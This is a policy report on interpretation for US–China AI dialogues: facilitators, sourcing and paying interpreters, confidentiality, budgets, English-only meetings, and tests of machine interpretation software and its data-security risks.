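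One reply is that a mediator doesn't need to be neutral. Jones advises facilitators to be "impartial but not neutral", meaning that they should treat everyone fairly but may give an opinion when they have a strong one. This fits a bilingual facilitator's job better than Touval's argument, which the article on Kosovo and Macedonia draws on, that biased mediators are often the most effective in international disputes. A mediator with ties to one side may be effective because that side listens to them, but such influence doesn't help anyone decide what a Chinese sentence means. Guest and colleagues add that facilitators should be open about why they took the role, because participants who later discover an unexpected motive will lose trust.

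A better remedy is to have two bilingual facilitators, one chosen by each delegation. Either can stop the discussion, and both must accept a restatement before it goes on the screen. They can also take turns, so that one listens for misunderstandings while the other runs the meeting. They will sometimes disagree about what a speaker meant. This may be embarrassing, but it shows everyone that the wording isn't clear yet, and they can ask the speaker.

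Finding two such people may be difficult. Hertog doubts that there will be enough bilingual mediators even for ordinary disputes, and an AI dialogue needs people who also understand the technology. Organizers should also test candidates' language ability. Belgium's official list offers mediation in 24 languages, but according to Hertog the mediators decide which ones they speak well enough, without being tested. An organizer could ask each candidate to listen to five minutes of a technical argument in Chinese and explain it in English, then do the reverse. A bilingual specialist should judge the result.

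If only one suitable person is available, that person should usually facilitate and leave the interpreting to others. One person can reasonably do both jobs at dinner, or for half an hour in a group of four. In a longer session, the facilitator should say which job they are doing each time they speak, with a phrase such as "I am interpreting now" or "This is my own comment." This sounds fussy, but it keeps the Chinese side from mistaking the facilitator's opinion for the American position.

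## Who supplies the interpreters, and who pays?

An organizer who leaves the interpreting to others still has to find the interpreters. Each delegation can bring its own, the host institution can provide them, an outside organizer can hire freelancers, or bilingual staff and students can help out. The choice affects who briefs the interpreters and who can catch their mistakes. Public accounts of the AI dialogues don't describe their arrangements, so the table shows how each one would normally work:

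| Who supplies the interpreters | Who chooses and briefs them | Who can check the interpretation | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each delegation | The head of that delegation | The other delegation's interpreter | The speaker says what they meant, and the interpreters find wording for it |
| The host institution | The host, with or without advice from the visitors | Bilingual visitors, if there are any | The chair asks the speaker, but visitors may not want to embarrass the host |
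| An outside organizer | The organizer, using papers from both delegations | The second interpreter and bilingual participants | The chair asks the speaker, and the interpreters correct themselves |
| Staff and students | Their boss or supervisor | Senior bilingual colleagues | A senior colleague often takes over |

A delegation's own interpreter already knows its positions and can tell it in private what the other side's interpreter left out. This matters more to the Americans, since most of those at the nuclear talks knew no Chinese. If only the Chinese delegation brings an interpreter, the Americans may have nobody who can check the interpreting in either direction.

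Using the host's interpreters is simpler, but a host is seldom neutral. In 2012, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association became the first Chinese co-host of the Hawaii dialogue. According to Wheeler, when the association was founded in 2001, a Chinese vice premier said its job was to explain China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world. The American host, the Naval Postgraduate School, is part of the US Navy.

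Chinese hosts may also need government approval. *中国科学院在华举办国际会议经费管理办法* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017), the Academy's provisional rules on paying for international conferences, requires the Academy to get the Foreign Ministry's consent before approving a conference that involves sensitive political issues. The Academy must refer conferences that touch on China's core interests or important international questions to the State Council, China's cabinet. The rules were written for the Academy's own institutes, not for Tsinghua or the Foreign Ministry's think tanks, but an Academy institute that hosted a dialogue on AI and security would probably have to follow them.

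An outside organizer can more easily find interpreters whom both delegations accept. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A neutral venue removes the home side's advantage, but the organizer may have to fly in interpreters if there are few good Chinese–English ones nearby.

Bilingual staff and students are tempting because they cost so little. The 2015 guide to reimbursing conference costs at Sun Yat-sen University's Zhongshan School of Medicine (*中山医学院公务接待及国际会议报销标准指引*) allows 5,000 yuan a day for a simultaneous interpreter, but only lunch, or 100 yuan to buy it, for a volunteer. At Xi'an Jiaotong University, hosts can't use the conference budget to pay anyone who already has a salary, including colleagues who interpret.

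A doctoral student in machine learning may know the vocabulary better than a professional interpreter, but few students would interrupt their own supervisor to ask whether a figure was in millions or billions. Students are more useful at meals, when mistakes do less harm and the professional interpreters need time to eat.

### Whose interpreter speaks for whom?

In official talks, each side's interpreter normally puts that side's words into the other language. At Anchorage in 2021, Zhang Jing put Yang Jiechi's Chinese into English, and the American interpreter put Blinken's English into Chinese. This custom lets each government choose who speaks for it in the other language. It also lets each side's interpreter listen for errors in the other's work. When Zhang turned Yang's "slaughter" into a reference to Black Lives Matter, an American interpreter following the Chinese could have passed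 Blinken a note about the change.

A disadvantage is that interpreters then work mostly from their native language into a foreign one. A Chinese interpreter is unlikely to misunderstand a Chinese official's slogan, but may put it into awkward English. Many conference interpreters prefer to work into their native language, where they have more ways to phrase something. Understanding the speaker is probably more important for a political statement, but in a fast technical talk, natural phrasing saves time and is easier to follow.

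The custom also determines how the delegations settle a dispute. Suppose a Chinese official offers to report *anquan* incidents, and her interpreter says "security incidents". The American interpreter suspects that the official meant accidents and passes a note to the head of the American delegation, who asks, "Would this cover malfunctions, attacks, or both?" The official answers, and her own interpreter corrects the English. If the American interpreter had announced the correction instead, the American delegation would have been deciding what the Chinese delegation had offered.

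American leaders haven't always insisted on the custom of bringing their own interpreter. When President Nixon met Mao Zedong in 1972, he brought no interpreter into the room, so the Americans had to trust the Chinese interpreter, Tang Wensheng.

The custom is harder to apply to simultaneous interpretation because interpreters need to relieve each other. Ideally each side would supply two interpreters, but that doubles the cost. A cheaper compromise is for each side to supply one and for the two to share a booth. While a Chinese participant speaks, the Chinese delegation's interpreter works and the American delegation's interpreter rests and listens for mistakes. This works well when participants take short turns. If a Chinese participant talks for 40 minutes, the American delegation's interpreter has to take over halfway through, and the delegations should agree in advance to allow this.

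### Freelancers and state interpreters

Freelance conference interpreters work for whoever hires them. Many belong to the International Association of Conference Interpreters, known by its French initials, AIIC. The 2018 version of its *Code of professional ethics* (2014) requires members to observe "the strictest secrecy" toward everyone about anything they learn at a closed meeting, and bars them from profiting from confidential information. A disciplinary committee can penalize members who break the code, but it has no power over interpreters who never joined or applied to join.

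That version has no explicit rule on impartiality, though other associations' codes have one. The code of SKTL, the Finnish association of translators and interpreters, requires an interpreter to be "an impartial mediator of the message" and forbids acting as an assistant or advocate for the people in the conversation. An organizer who hires AIIC members should therefore require impartiality in the contract.

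AIIC members also promise to insist on certain working conditions, some of which could surprise the organizer of a small dialogue:

- They don't normally work in a booth without a colleague who can relieve them.
- They agree to whispered interpretation only in exceptional circumstances.
- They require working papers and prepared speeches in advance, and ask for a briefing when they need one.
- They do no other job at a conference where they are interpreting.

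The last condition rules out asking an interpreter to take the minutes or help run the discussion. Given the condition on whispering, an organizer who wants an interpreter to whisper to a retired general at dinner should raise this before signing the contract.

State interpreters are officials or contractors who serve one government. In the United States, the State Department's Office of Language Services supplies interpreters for the president and the secretary of state. Laura Burian, a professional interpreter and dean, said in Middlebury's *The Ethics of Interpretation* that these interpreters typically hold a top secret clearance and treat every conversation they interpret as top secret. She added that the law prevents diplomatic interpreters from talking about what happened in the room.

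China's state interpreters have a longer history of political training. In *Evolution of interpreting as a social practice in China*, Binhua Wang (2023) selected about 50 articles from Chinese journals to trace how interpreters, trainers and researchers have described the job since the late 1970s. Li Yueran, who interpreted Russian for the first generation of Communist leaders, wrote in 1980 that interpreters must know the Party's foreign policy. He described the interpreter as the speaker's tool, but an active one that thinks for itself. Twenty years later, another author wrote that diplomatic interpreters must align with the government's position, understand its policies thoroughly, and convey messages discreetly and precisely.

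Discretion can conflict with precision. An interpreter who knows that the government avoids a certain phrase may leave it out when a tired delegate uses it. But knowing policy can also make an interpreter more accurate. For example, they may recognize a quotation from a Party document and use its official English version.

The two backgrounds overlap more than their codes suggest. The United Nations set up a training program in Beijing in 1979 that had produced nearly 100 interpreters by 1993. Many joined Chinese ministries and embassies, while others went to international organizations. A private market emerged in the mid-1990s and grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A Chinese interpreter at an AI dialogue today may be a freelancer from Shanghai who has never worked for the state.

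Chinese freelancers and their clients may still have different expectations from AIIC's. Wang describes a 2015 survey in which business interpreters and clients in China agreed that the interpreter's job was to coordinate as well as translate. A Chinese host might therefore be pleased when an interpreter smooths over a disagreement, while the American guests would see it as a breach of professional ethics. China piloted a national accreditation test for translators and interpreters in 2003, but four years later one author was still calling for it to cover professional ethics. Organizers should explain the rules to everyone they hire, even those with good credentials.

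State interpreters and freelancers both changed the tone of remarks in the studies described earlier, so neither background guarantees a faithful interpretation. A delegation can learn more by testing an interpreter on ten minutes of technical argument than by asking who used to employ them.

### Secrecy and suspicion

Participants may fear that an interpreter will report to an intelligence service. Suspicion of spying has already damaged scientific contacts between the two countries. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories held official exchanges from 1994 to 1998. In May 1999, a US House committee claimed that China had stolen secret information about seven American nuclear warheads. Around the same time, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called an accident.

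A group of American nuclear scientists was visiting China at the time. At a dinner for them, Hu Side, then head of China's nuclear weapons laboratories, reportedly told them they had "seriously and probably permanently damaged" the exchanges. He also said that the United States was using Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist suspected of espionage, as a scapegoat. Lee was never convicted of spying. The official laboratory exchanges ended, but Wheeler found that unofficial nuclear talks continued.

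Interpreters are easy to suspect because they understand both sides and nobody knows them well, although nobody in Wheeler's account blamed one. Both sides may distrust Chinese American interpreters, as they do Chinese American facilitators. An organizer can reduce this distrust by applying the same checks to every interpreter, regardless of ethnicity.

Participants in most of these meetings tell their governments what happened, so the governments don't need an interpreter to find out. In 2012 the Chinese co-host of the Hawaii dialogue told the Americans that the discussions informed the work of China's foreign and defense ministries. Glosny and colleagues wrote a public report on the same meeting, and US government readers could request a more detailed one. One of the Chinese institutes that takes part in nuclear dialogues is reportedly affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's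 main civilian intelligence agency.

An interpreter does have access to some things that the other delegation doesn't, such as draft slides, the list of points a speaker may decide to drop, and remarks that colleagues whisper to each other. Organizers should concentrate on protecting these. Several safeguards can help:

- **Both delegations approve the interpreters by name.** They should know who employs each interpreter and who is paying for the meeting.
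- **Everyone with access signs the same undertaking.** This includes the sound technician, who hears everything the interpreters hear. It should cover papers and overheard remarks as well as the sessions.
- **Nobody records the sessions.** The technician should check that the interpretation system isn't recording either. Infrared headsets are safer than radio ones because infrared signals don't pass through walls.
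- **The organizer collects and destroys the interpreters' notes.** Photographers managed to read an interpreter's notes at the Beijing summit in May 2026, so a notepad shouldn't be left on a desk during lunch.
- **Each delegation has a private room.** The other side's interpreter stays out of it.

Because recordings are banned, two participants who disagree a week later about what the interpreter said have no way to check. This makes the shared bilingual record on the screen more important.

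A signed confidentiality undertaking also has limits. If an interpreter breaks it, AIIC can discipline them if they are a member, and the organizer can refuse to pay or sue. But interpreters who work for a government can't reliably promise to keep secrets from it, because it may order them to report. American participants also have to follow counterintelligence rules. It is more honest to ask state interpreters to keep the discussion from the press and other outsiders, and to tell participants that their governments may hear about it.

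### What two days of interpretation cost

The clearest published prices come from China. Xi'an Jiaotong University allows 5,000 yuan a day for each simultaneous interpreter who works in an official UN language, such as English or Chinese, and 6,000 yuan for other languages. The Zhongshan School of Medicine uses the same 5,000-yuan figure. Both probably took the figure from a 2015 Finance Ministry rule on international conferences, which the Academy of Sciences cites in its own rules.

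The budget below applies these rates to a two-day meeting of 30 people in China, with six hours of sessions a day. It assumes that the interpreters live locally, that consecutive interpreters charge the same as simultaneous ones, and that the host has 20,000 characters of papers translated at the universities' rate of 200 yuan per thousand.

| | Simultaneous | Consecutive |
|---|---|---|
| Two interpreters for two days | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan |
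| Equipment, at 50 yuan per person per day | 3,000 yuan | None |
| Translation of papers | 4,000 yuan | 4,000 yuan |
| **Total** | **27,000 yuan** | **24,000 yuan** |
| Original speech | About 12 hours | About 6 hours |
| Cost per hour of original speech | 2,250 yuan | 4,000 yuan |

At seven yuan to the dollar, simultaneous interpretation would cost about $3,900 and consecutive about $3,400. Consecutive would cost slightly less overall but much more per hour of discussion. Hiring only one consecutive interpreter would cut the total to 14,000 yuan ($2,000), but each hour of speech would still cost a little more than with simultaneous interpretation, and the interpreter would be exhausted.

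An organizer could make up for the lost time by adding two days, which would cost another 20,000 yuan in interpreters' fees. Under the Academy's rules, a host may also spend up to 1,200 yuan per person per day on the venue, meals and most other conference costs, so two extra days for 30 people could add as much as 72,000 yuan. Participants would also have to free up two more days, which may be harder for them than finding the money.

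The actual cost could be considerably higher. The 5,000-yuan ceiling dates from 2015, and an experienced interpreter who understands AI may now charge more. The equipment allowance is also poorly suited to small meetings. A host gets 15,000 yuan a day for a conference of 300 people but only 1,500 yuan for a dialogue of 30, although both may need the same booth.

Splitting into small groups raises the cost further. At the 2011 meeting in Hawaii, participants split into three groups for an afternoon. Giving each group two interpreters would require four more people. If they charged for a full day, they would add 20,000 yuan, bringing the total for simultaneous interpretation to 47,000 yuan.

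A Chinese host may have trouble getting the money approved. Under the Academy's rules, international academic conferences generally have no simultaneous interpretation. An institute that needs it for a special reason sets its own rate, which its management has to approve. It can pay for an interpreter's fee and, if necessary, an economy flight from abroad, but not for hotel, meals or local transport. These rules suit a security dialogue less well than a physics conference where everyone presents in English, and a foreign partner may have to pay for what the host can't.

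Organizers can't use Chinese ceilings to budget for a meeting in Hawaii or a neutral country. AIIC has negotiated agreements with the United Nations, the European Union and NATO that cover all interpreters, and the UN rates would be a sensible starting point. The budget below uses round numbers chosen for illustration, not quoted rates:

| | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three interpreters for two days | $1,500 per day each | $9,000 |
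| A half-day briefing | $750 each | $2,250 |
| Flights and lodging | $2,000 each | $6,000 |
| Booth, headsets and technician for two days | $2,500 per day | $5,000 |
| **Total for simultaneous interpretation** | | **$22,250** |

The third interpreter covers lunches and lets the others rest. Without the equipment, consecutive interpretation by the same team would cost $17,250.

Lindsey and colleagues put the cost of the whole 2011 Hawaii dialogue project at $178,903, and Glosny and colleagues put the 2012 one at $174,937. Both title pages give a single total, with no separate figure for interpreters. The hypothetical $22,250 bill would be 12% or 13% of these budgets, or about 19% if the interpreters charged twice as much. Prices have risen since 2012, so the share of a comparable budget today would probably be smaller.

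Wheeler called interpreters "an expensive proposition" for the organizers of unofficial dialogues and noted that many Asia-Pacific dialogues were poorly funded. An extra $22,250 is a lot for a poorly funded organizer. But the 2012 meeting had eight Chinese and 25 American participants, at about $5,300 a person, so interpretation would have cost about as much as four participants. Inviting 21 Americans instead of 25 might not have saved the full amount, since some of their employers may have paid for their travel. Still, the Americans had come to learn what the Chinese participants thought, and a good interpreter would have contributed more to that than a 22nd American.

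### Who funds the dialogues?

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the Hawaii talks partly to improve American knowledge of China's nuclear strategy and capabilities, as Lindsey and colleagues stated openly in their report. A Chinese participant who knew this might reasonably have wondered whether an interpreter paid from the same budget was also there to collect information. Relying on a single government agency was also risky for the organizers, who lost its support for the Beijing series in 2019.

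Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Brookings names the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, Andrew Forrest's Australian charity, as funders, but does not mention interpreters. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a different host, so someone else may pay for their interpreters.

Private funding avoids the suspicion that defense funding attracts, but a foundation has its own interests. Forrest's claim that the glossary led to an agreement between two presidents shows how much a funder may want a dialogue to succeed. An interpreter who depends on the same funder for the next contract might be reluctant to point out that an apparent agreement rests on a mistranslation.

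Organizers can separate paying the interpreters from supervising them. The foundation can put the money into the general budget, while the heads of the two delegations jointly choose the interpreters and hear any complaints. Neither delegation should be able to dismiss an interpreter on its own, because it might dismiss one for accurately interpreting something embarrassing.

Organizers could also publish what they spend on language services. The Academy of Sciences already requires its institutes to post an itemized account of each international conference for at least a week, starting a month after the conference ends. An entry such as "two interpreters, two days, 20,000 yuan" would help the next organizer budget without revealing what participants said.

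## Can a dialogue do without human interpreters?

Instead of hiring human interpreters, organizers could hold the meeting in English or use interpreting software. English works for a small group of AI researchers who speak it fluently, but it excludes people who don't and leaves all the language work to the Chinese side. By early 2026, the best software conveyed the meaning of a prepared English speech better than most of the human interpreters in one test. It did much worse with unscripted conversation, which makes up most of a good dialogue.

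### The case for English

When everyone speaks English, participants can interrupt, joke and ask follow-up questions without waiting for an interpreter. They also avoid the risk that an interpreter will turn "might" into "must", and no outsider has to hear the discussion. AI researchers share a technical literature in English, so they can talk about "sandbagging" without first agreeing on a Chinese word for it.

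Students from Georgetown University and Peking University held online dialogues in English in fall 2025. In *Beyond Headlines*, Willis (2026) recalls expecting a rigid, awkward conversation, but it became easier once his group had talked about their hometowns and the music they liked. They went on to discuss climate change, technology and geopolitics without avoiding the difficult points. Willis was on the American side, which had the easier task, so the Chinese students might describe the sessions differently.

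### What English costs the Chinese side

Wang, Fussell and Cosley (2013), in *Machine translation vs. common language*, paired English-speaking Americans with native Mandarin speakers from China and asked each pair to brainstorm. Some pairs wrote to each other in English. In others, each person wrote in their own language and software translated the messages. The Chinese participants found it easier to produce ideas with the software, but both sides found the translated messages harder to understand than English ones.

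Translation software has improved greatly since 2013, so the second result is probably out of date. The first is more likely to hold, because it depends on how hard people find it to express ideas in a foreign language. Wang, Fussell and Cosley also cite two 1990s studies in which Takano and Noda described a temporary decline in people's thinking ability while they process a foreign language. The decline is greater when the foreign language is very different from their own, as English is from Chinese. Americans may therefore underestimate a Chinese colleague who is using part of their attention to find English words.

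In a spoken meeting, unlike in written messages, someone who needs three seconds to prepare an English sentence often loses the turn to someone who can speak immediately. The chair can help by calling on people in order, or by giving everyone a minute to write down their answer before anyone speaks.

Holding a dialogue in English also hides translation problems instead of removing them. A Chinese participant who thinks of 安全 (*anquan*) and says "security" has chosen one of the word's meanings, just as an interpreter would have. But nobody heard the Chinese word, so even a bilingual facilitator has little reason to suspect that the speaker meant "safety".

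The larger problem is that holding the dialogue in English limits who attends, as Guest and colleagues warned. If a Chinese delegation must argue in English for two days about AI and nuclear command, a general who has run a command center, a lawyer who drafts AI rules and an engineer who tests military software may all stay at home, while the Americans can send anyone they like.

As a compromise, Wang, Fussell and Cosley suggest translating what people contribute in their own language but leaving the English they receive as it is. In a dialogue, this would mean interpreting only the Chinese remarks, which also saves time when the interpreting is consecutive. It suits the many people who understand English better than they speak it. An organizer can also hold a meeting in English and keep an interpreter in the room for anyone who gets stuck.

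### How software interprets speech

Most commercial systems work in steps. One program turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud, though many products show captions instead. A mistake in the first step usually carries through to the end. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) tested five products and found that one transcribed "raw computing power" as "rule computing power", so its Chinese text referred to computing power that has rules.

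A newer design turns speech in one language directly into speech in the other. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, works this way and can imitate the speaker's voice, according to *UniSS* (2025). A direct system could in principle preserve a speaker's emphasis, which a transcript loses. But *UniSS* reports that speech from such systems was often noisy and that the imitated voices did not always reproduce emotion or emphasis.

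Copying a speaker's voice in machine interpretation seems a poor idea in diplomacy. American listeners would hear a Chinese general's voice speak English words that the general never chose, and might forget that the words came from a machine. A plain synthetic voice makes this harder to forget.

Software faces the same trade-off over lag as a human interpreter. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues explain in *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) that a long lag can grow during a speech until the interpreter has to rush to catch up. Software doesn't forget what it has heard, but it can also fall behind. When interpreters at the World Health Organization tested a product called Wordly, the lag sometimes exceeded 32 seconds and the product never delivered the last sentences of some speeches, according to WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025).

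Other systems are much faster. ByteDance advertised a three-second lag when it released Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 in July 2025. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) measured the system's lag at 5.3 seconds from English to Chinese on a set of recorded talks, though ByteDance may have measured lag differently. The system scored 72.8 on xCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality with a maximum of 100. On a second set of recordings, two rival systems were more than two seconds faster but translated less well.

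Part of the delay occurs because Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 often collects a whole clause before it speaks. *CRESiST* (2026) describes a method that decides word by word whether to translate or wait, and shows it starting sooner on a sample sentence. This helps when the Chinese and English have similar word order. In the earlier example about model weights, where the key noun comes last in Chinese, even a word-by-word system has to wait or guess.

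Translated captions can arrive faster than translated speech. *CMU's IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation System* (Ouyang, Xu and Li, 2025) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system that translated English speech into Chinese text with a lag of 2.7 seconds. It scored 44.3 on BLEU, which counts how many short strings of words match a reference translation. BLEU and xCOMET-XL use different scales, so these scores don't show which system translates better.

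A few seconds' difference in delay may also matter less to listeners than engineers assume. For *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals* (Zhang and Nakamura, 2026), two senior interpreters rated how prompt their colleagues sounded in 622 short passages between Chinese and English. The delay before each passage explained only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Adding wording, sentence structure and estimated quality raised this to over 40%. Listeners who aren't interpreters may judge differently.

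### Prepared speeches and real conversation

Ding, who trains interpreters at the Middlebury Institute in California, compared the five products with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students in February 2026. The products were Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. Everyone interpreted the same two English recordings into Chinese, each split into two parts. One was a 2023 speech about AI by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and the other was an unscripted 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic.

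Two experts counted errors of meaning, with five minor errors equal to one major one, and separately scored the quality of the Chinese out of 100. The table shows the best product on each measure:

| Passage | Best product's errors | Interpreters it beat on meaning, out of 26 | Best product's Chinese | Professionals' average Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, part 1 | 7.0 | 22 | 65 | 72 |
| Speech, part 2 | 7.0 | 21 | 70 | 70 |
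| Interview, part 1 | 14.4 | 3 | 60 | 73 |
| Interview, part 2 | 14.4 | 10 | 55 | 75 |

On the speech, the best product conveyed the meaning better than most of the interpreters. On the interview, it made twice as many errors, while the professionals averaged 7.9 in the first part and 9.1 in the second. Two of the five products did worse than every human on all four passages. Ding doesn't say which product was which, so an organizer can't use the results to choose one.

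People and software also made different kinds of mistakes. On the second part of the speech, the eight best interpreters each left out about ten minor details or list items, and the best product left out none. But the product seriously distorted the meaning four times, while the interpreters did so about once on average. Such distortions can do more harm than missing details, because a listener may act on a sentence that is fluent but false.

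Some of the false sentences would cause real trouble in an AI dialogue:

| What people said in English | What a product said in Chinese |
|---|---|
| "some engineering leads within Anthropic" have stopped writing code | There have been leaks of engineering information inside Anthropic, and who did it? |
| Models keep improving, and "that march has just been constant" | The month of March has been very stable |
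| "Thank you for having me." "Not at all." | Thank you for not making me attend in person |

Four of the five products mistook "march" in "the march of progress" for the month, but none of the interpreters did. The last mistake happened because the product ran two speakers' words together. None of the five products showed who was speaking.

Ding was one of the two experts who scored the results, and knew some of the interpreters. To reduce bias, the experts scored the software's output from anonymous transcripts mixed with human ones. As an interpreter trainer, Ding also has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well software handles speeches. A more serious weakness is the use of only one recording for each kind of speech. Amodei also spoke faster than Sunak, so the lack of a script may not fully explain the difference.

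Earlier studies had reached more favorable conclusions about software. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that an English–Chinese system had matched human interpreters on mostly unprepared speech. But Ding points out that they took their benchmark for human performance from published research instead of asking interpreters to work on the same speeches.

WHO's results were far worse for the software. Its staff and two interpretation teachers graded 90 interpretations of speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, in six languages. Only one, from English into French, reached the pass mark of 75%. Interpretations into Chinese averaged 40%, the lowest of any language. When a Chinese speaker mentioned "stratified health", listeners in every other language heard "airplane health", probably because *fenji* ("graded") sounds like *feiji* ("airplane"). The graders were judging a possible replacement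 for their own department, but they published their criteria, and any grader would mark down mistakes like "airplane health".

### What the tests leave out

Almost all the newer Chinese–English results are for interpretation into Chinese. The Americans at the nuclear dialogues needed interpretation into English, since most of them knew no Chinese. A system that interprets Sunak well into Chinese could still fail on a retired Chinese general, and Ding's study doesn't show whether it would.

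The recordings were also easier to interpret than a meeting would be. Both of Ding's speakers were native English speakers with standard accents, and the software received clean sound directly from the recording. In a conference room, it might have to follow an engineer with a strong Sichuan accent through coughing and interruptions. Neither recording had much specialized vocabulary, so the test provides little evidence of how well the software handles new AI terms. Ding did not score delivery, so the test did not measure tone of voice.

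When scoring the software, Ding used only the final captions. Caption software often revises captions as the speaker continues a sentence, so someone at the meeting may have read an earlier, wrong version and looked away before the correction.

In other ways the test was hard on the human interpreters. They learned the topic only when they arrived and received no papers, whereas in a well-run dialogue they would have the slides and a term list days ahead.

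The products have changed since February 2026, and AI models have been improving quickly. An organizer who wants to use one of these products should test the current version on ten minutes of unscripted argument in each direction, with speakers like those who will attend.

### Who uses automatic interpretation?

None of the public accounts of the US–China AI dialogues mentions automatic interpretation. International organizations have tried it mainly at informal meetings. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, tested it at its AI for Good summits in 2023 and 2024. Delegates said it was good enough for general information in most languages, according to ITU's *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025). Interprefy (2025), which supplied the software, announced that it would also supply the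 2025 summit.

ITU still considered the quality of automatic interpretation too low for negotiations, attempts to build consensus, or highly technical or sensitive discussions. A US–China AI dialogue may involve all of these. WHO allows automatic interpretation only at internal staff meetings, and recommends that people who understand the languages attend.

The United Nations is moving toward more automation, partly because it is short of money. On September 4, 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on multilingualism. Andorra's representative summarized it as encouraging the secretary-general to use machine translation and AI drafting tools under human oversight (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). These tools are for documents, and the summary didn't mention automatic interpretation. That summer, more than 80 international organizations also discussed AI at their annual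 meeting on language services and set up a task force on language technologies (European Commission, *International cooperation in language services*, 2026).

Interpreters' associations oppose replacing human interpreters with machines. The International Federation of Translators' *Position Paper on the Use of AI in Interpreting* (2024) rejects unsupervised machine interpreting as too risky. AIIC calls AI "just a tool" in its campaign *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*, but has also published questions that interpreters can use to advise clients. According to *A Guide To Help You Talk to Interpreting Clients About AI*, automatic interpretation is an option only if the interpretation isn't critical to the event, the speeches are highly scripted, the languages are common, and nobody uses humor, emotion or cultural references. A US–China dialogue meets only the condition about languages.

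These associations are protecting their members' jobs, so their opinions alone shouldn't settle the matter. But the companies have an interest too, and none of those ITU contacted could supply an objective evaluation of its product.

Some arguments for human interpreters are weaker than they seem. In *Beyond linguistic fluency*, Arzik Erzurumlu (2026) describes interpreting President Trump's remarks at the 2026 NATO summit for a broadcaster when he called Iran the "Islamic Republic of Japan". She presents the moment as proof that people are irreplaceable, but a good language model would probably notice the slip too. Deciding whether to correct it is harder, since listeners may want to know what the president actually said.

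A better argument for human interpreters is responsibility. Fantinuoli (2025), in *Interpreting without intelligence*, expects that there may still be reasons to prefer them as machines improve. One such reason is that a delegation can question an interpreter about a disputed sentence. If software produced the sentence, the delegation can only run the software again and may get a different translation.

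The savings also depend on where the meeting takes place. ITU put the price of automatic interpretation at $150 to $300 an hour, or $1,800 to $3,600 for 12 hours. At the Chinese rates in the earlier budget, two human interpreters would cost about $2,900, so an organizer in China might save nothing. If the organizer would have to fly interpreters to a neutral venue, the savings could be close to $20,000.

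### Where does the speech go?

Most automatic translation services send what people say to a company's servers. Encryption protects the speech in transit, but the company's computers have to decrypt it to translate it. ITU reduces the risk by using these services only for low-sensitivity meetings, a rule that would exclude a closed-door dialogue on AI and national security.

Ding tested five products, four from Chinese companies and one from Microsoft. Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data, including data stored abroad. Each delegation is therefore unlikely to trust the other country's product. If each used its own country's product, companies in both countries would receive audio of the whole meeting.

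A company may promise not to keep recordings, but participants can't check this. Recordings are also sensitive because a voice can identify a person, which is why Ding is not releasing the interpreters' recordings publicly. Two days of clear speech from a senior official would also help someone fake the official's voice.

Running the software on a computer in the room avoids the company's servers. *Secure and scalable speech transcription for local and HPC* (Bernabeu, 2025) presents a transcription system that runs entirely on the user's own machines, using Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI that anyone can download. It produces transcripts, not live interpretation, but researchers at Charles University in Prague have combined Whisper with a downloadable translation model to translate English speech into Chinese. Their system works in real time only on suitable hardware, according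 to *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission* (2025). The Carnegie Mellon system uses a fairly small version of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it should run on one powerful computer.

Both systems came from a research competition, and an organizer would need an engineer to make either one work reliably in a meeting. For Chinese into English, the engineer would have to adapt them or find another model.

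A local system also requires both delegations to trust whoever owns the computer. Hidden software could save the discussion offline and send it out once someone reconnects the machine. Each delegation could provide one technician, and the two could set up the computer together, remove its wireless hardware, turn off all saving, and destroy the drive afterward. Security officials on either side might still refuse, so the organizers should settle this with them before buying anything.

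Caption software keeps a record of what people say unless someone makes sure it deletes the text. Participants who have agreed not to record may be uncomfortable seeing their exact words on a screen, even if nobody saves them.

### Using software alongside interpreters

If both delegations accept a local system, its simplest use is to show English captions while someone speaks English. Chinese participants who read English better than they understand it by ear can then follow without an interpreter. Skipping translation removes one source of error. But speech recognition mistakes caused most of the serious errors that Ding's products made on the prepared speech, so the captions will probably still contain some wrong words.

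Captions that translate Chinese into English could also be used to check a human interpreter. Suppose the interpreter says that a Chinese company "will inspect" its models while the caption reads "will evaluate". An American who knows no Chinese can't tell which is right, but can ask the speaker for an example.

When the caption and the interpreter disagree, the caption will often be wrong. On the first part of the interview, Ding's best product made 11 major errors in about seven minutes, or about one every 40 seconds. If participants stopped the meeting for each one, they would get little done, and they might come to doubt a good interpreter. Robertson and Díaz (2022) point out in *Understanding and Being Understood* that users with limited language skills have difficulty noticing mistranslations and recovering from them. It is therefore better to show these captions only to a bilingual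 facilitator, who can ignore the false alarms.

Captions shouldn't become the record either. The UN publishes automatic transcripts of its meetings with a warning that they are not official. In the transcript of the September session, what seems to be the same resolution appears as 79/232 in one sentence and 79/237 a few sentences later. A reader can't tell whether the speaker, an interpreter or the software made the mistake.

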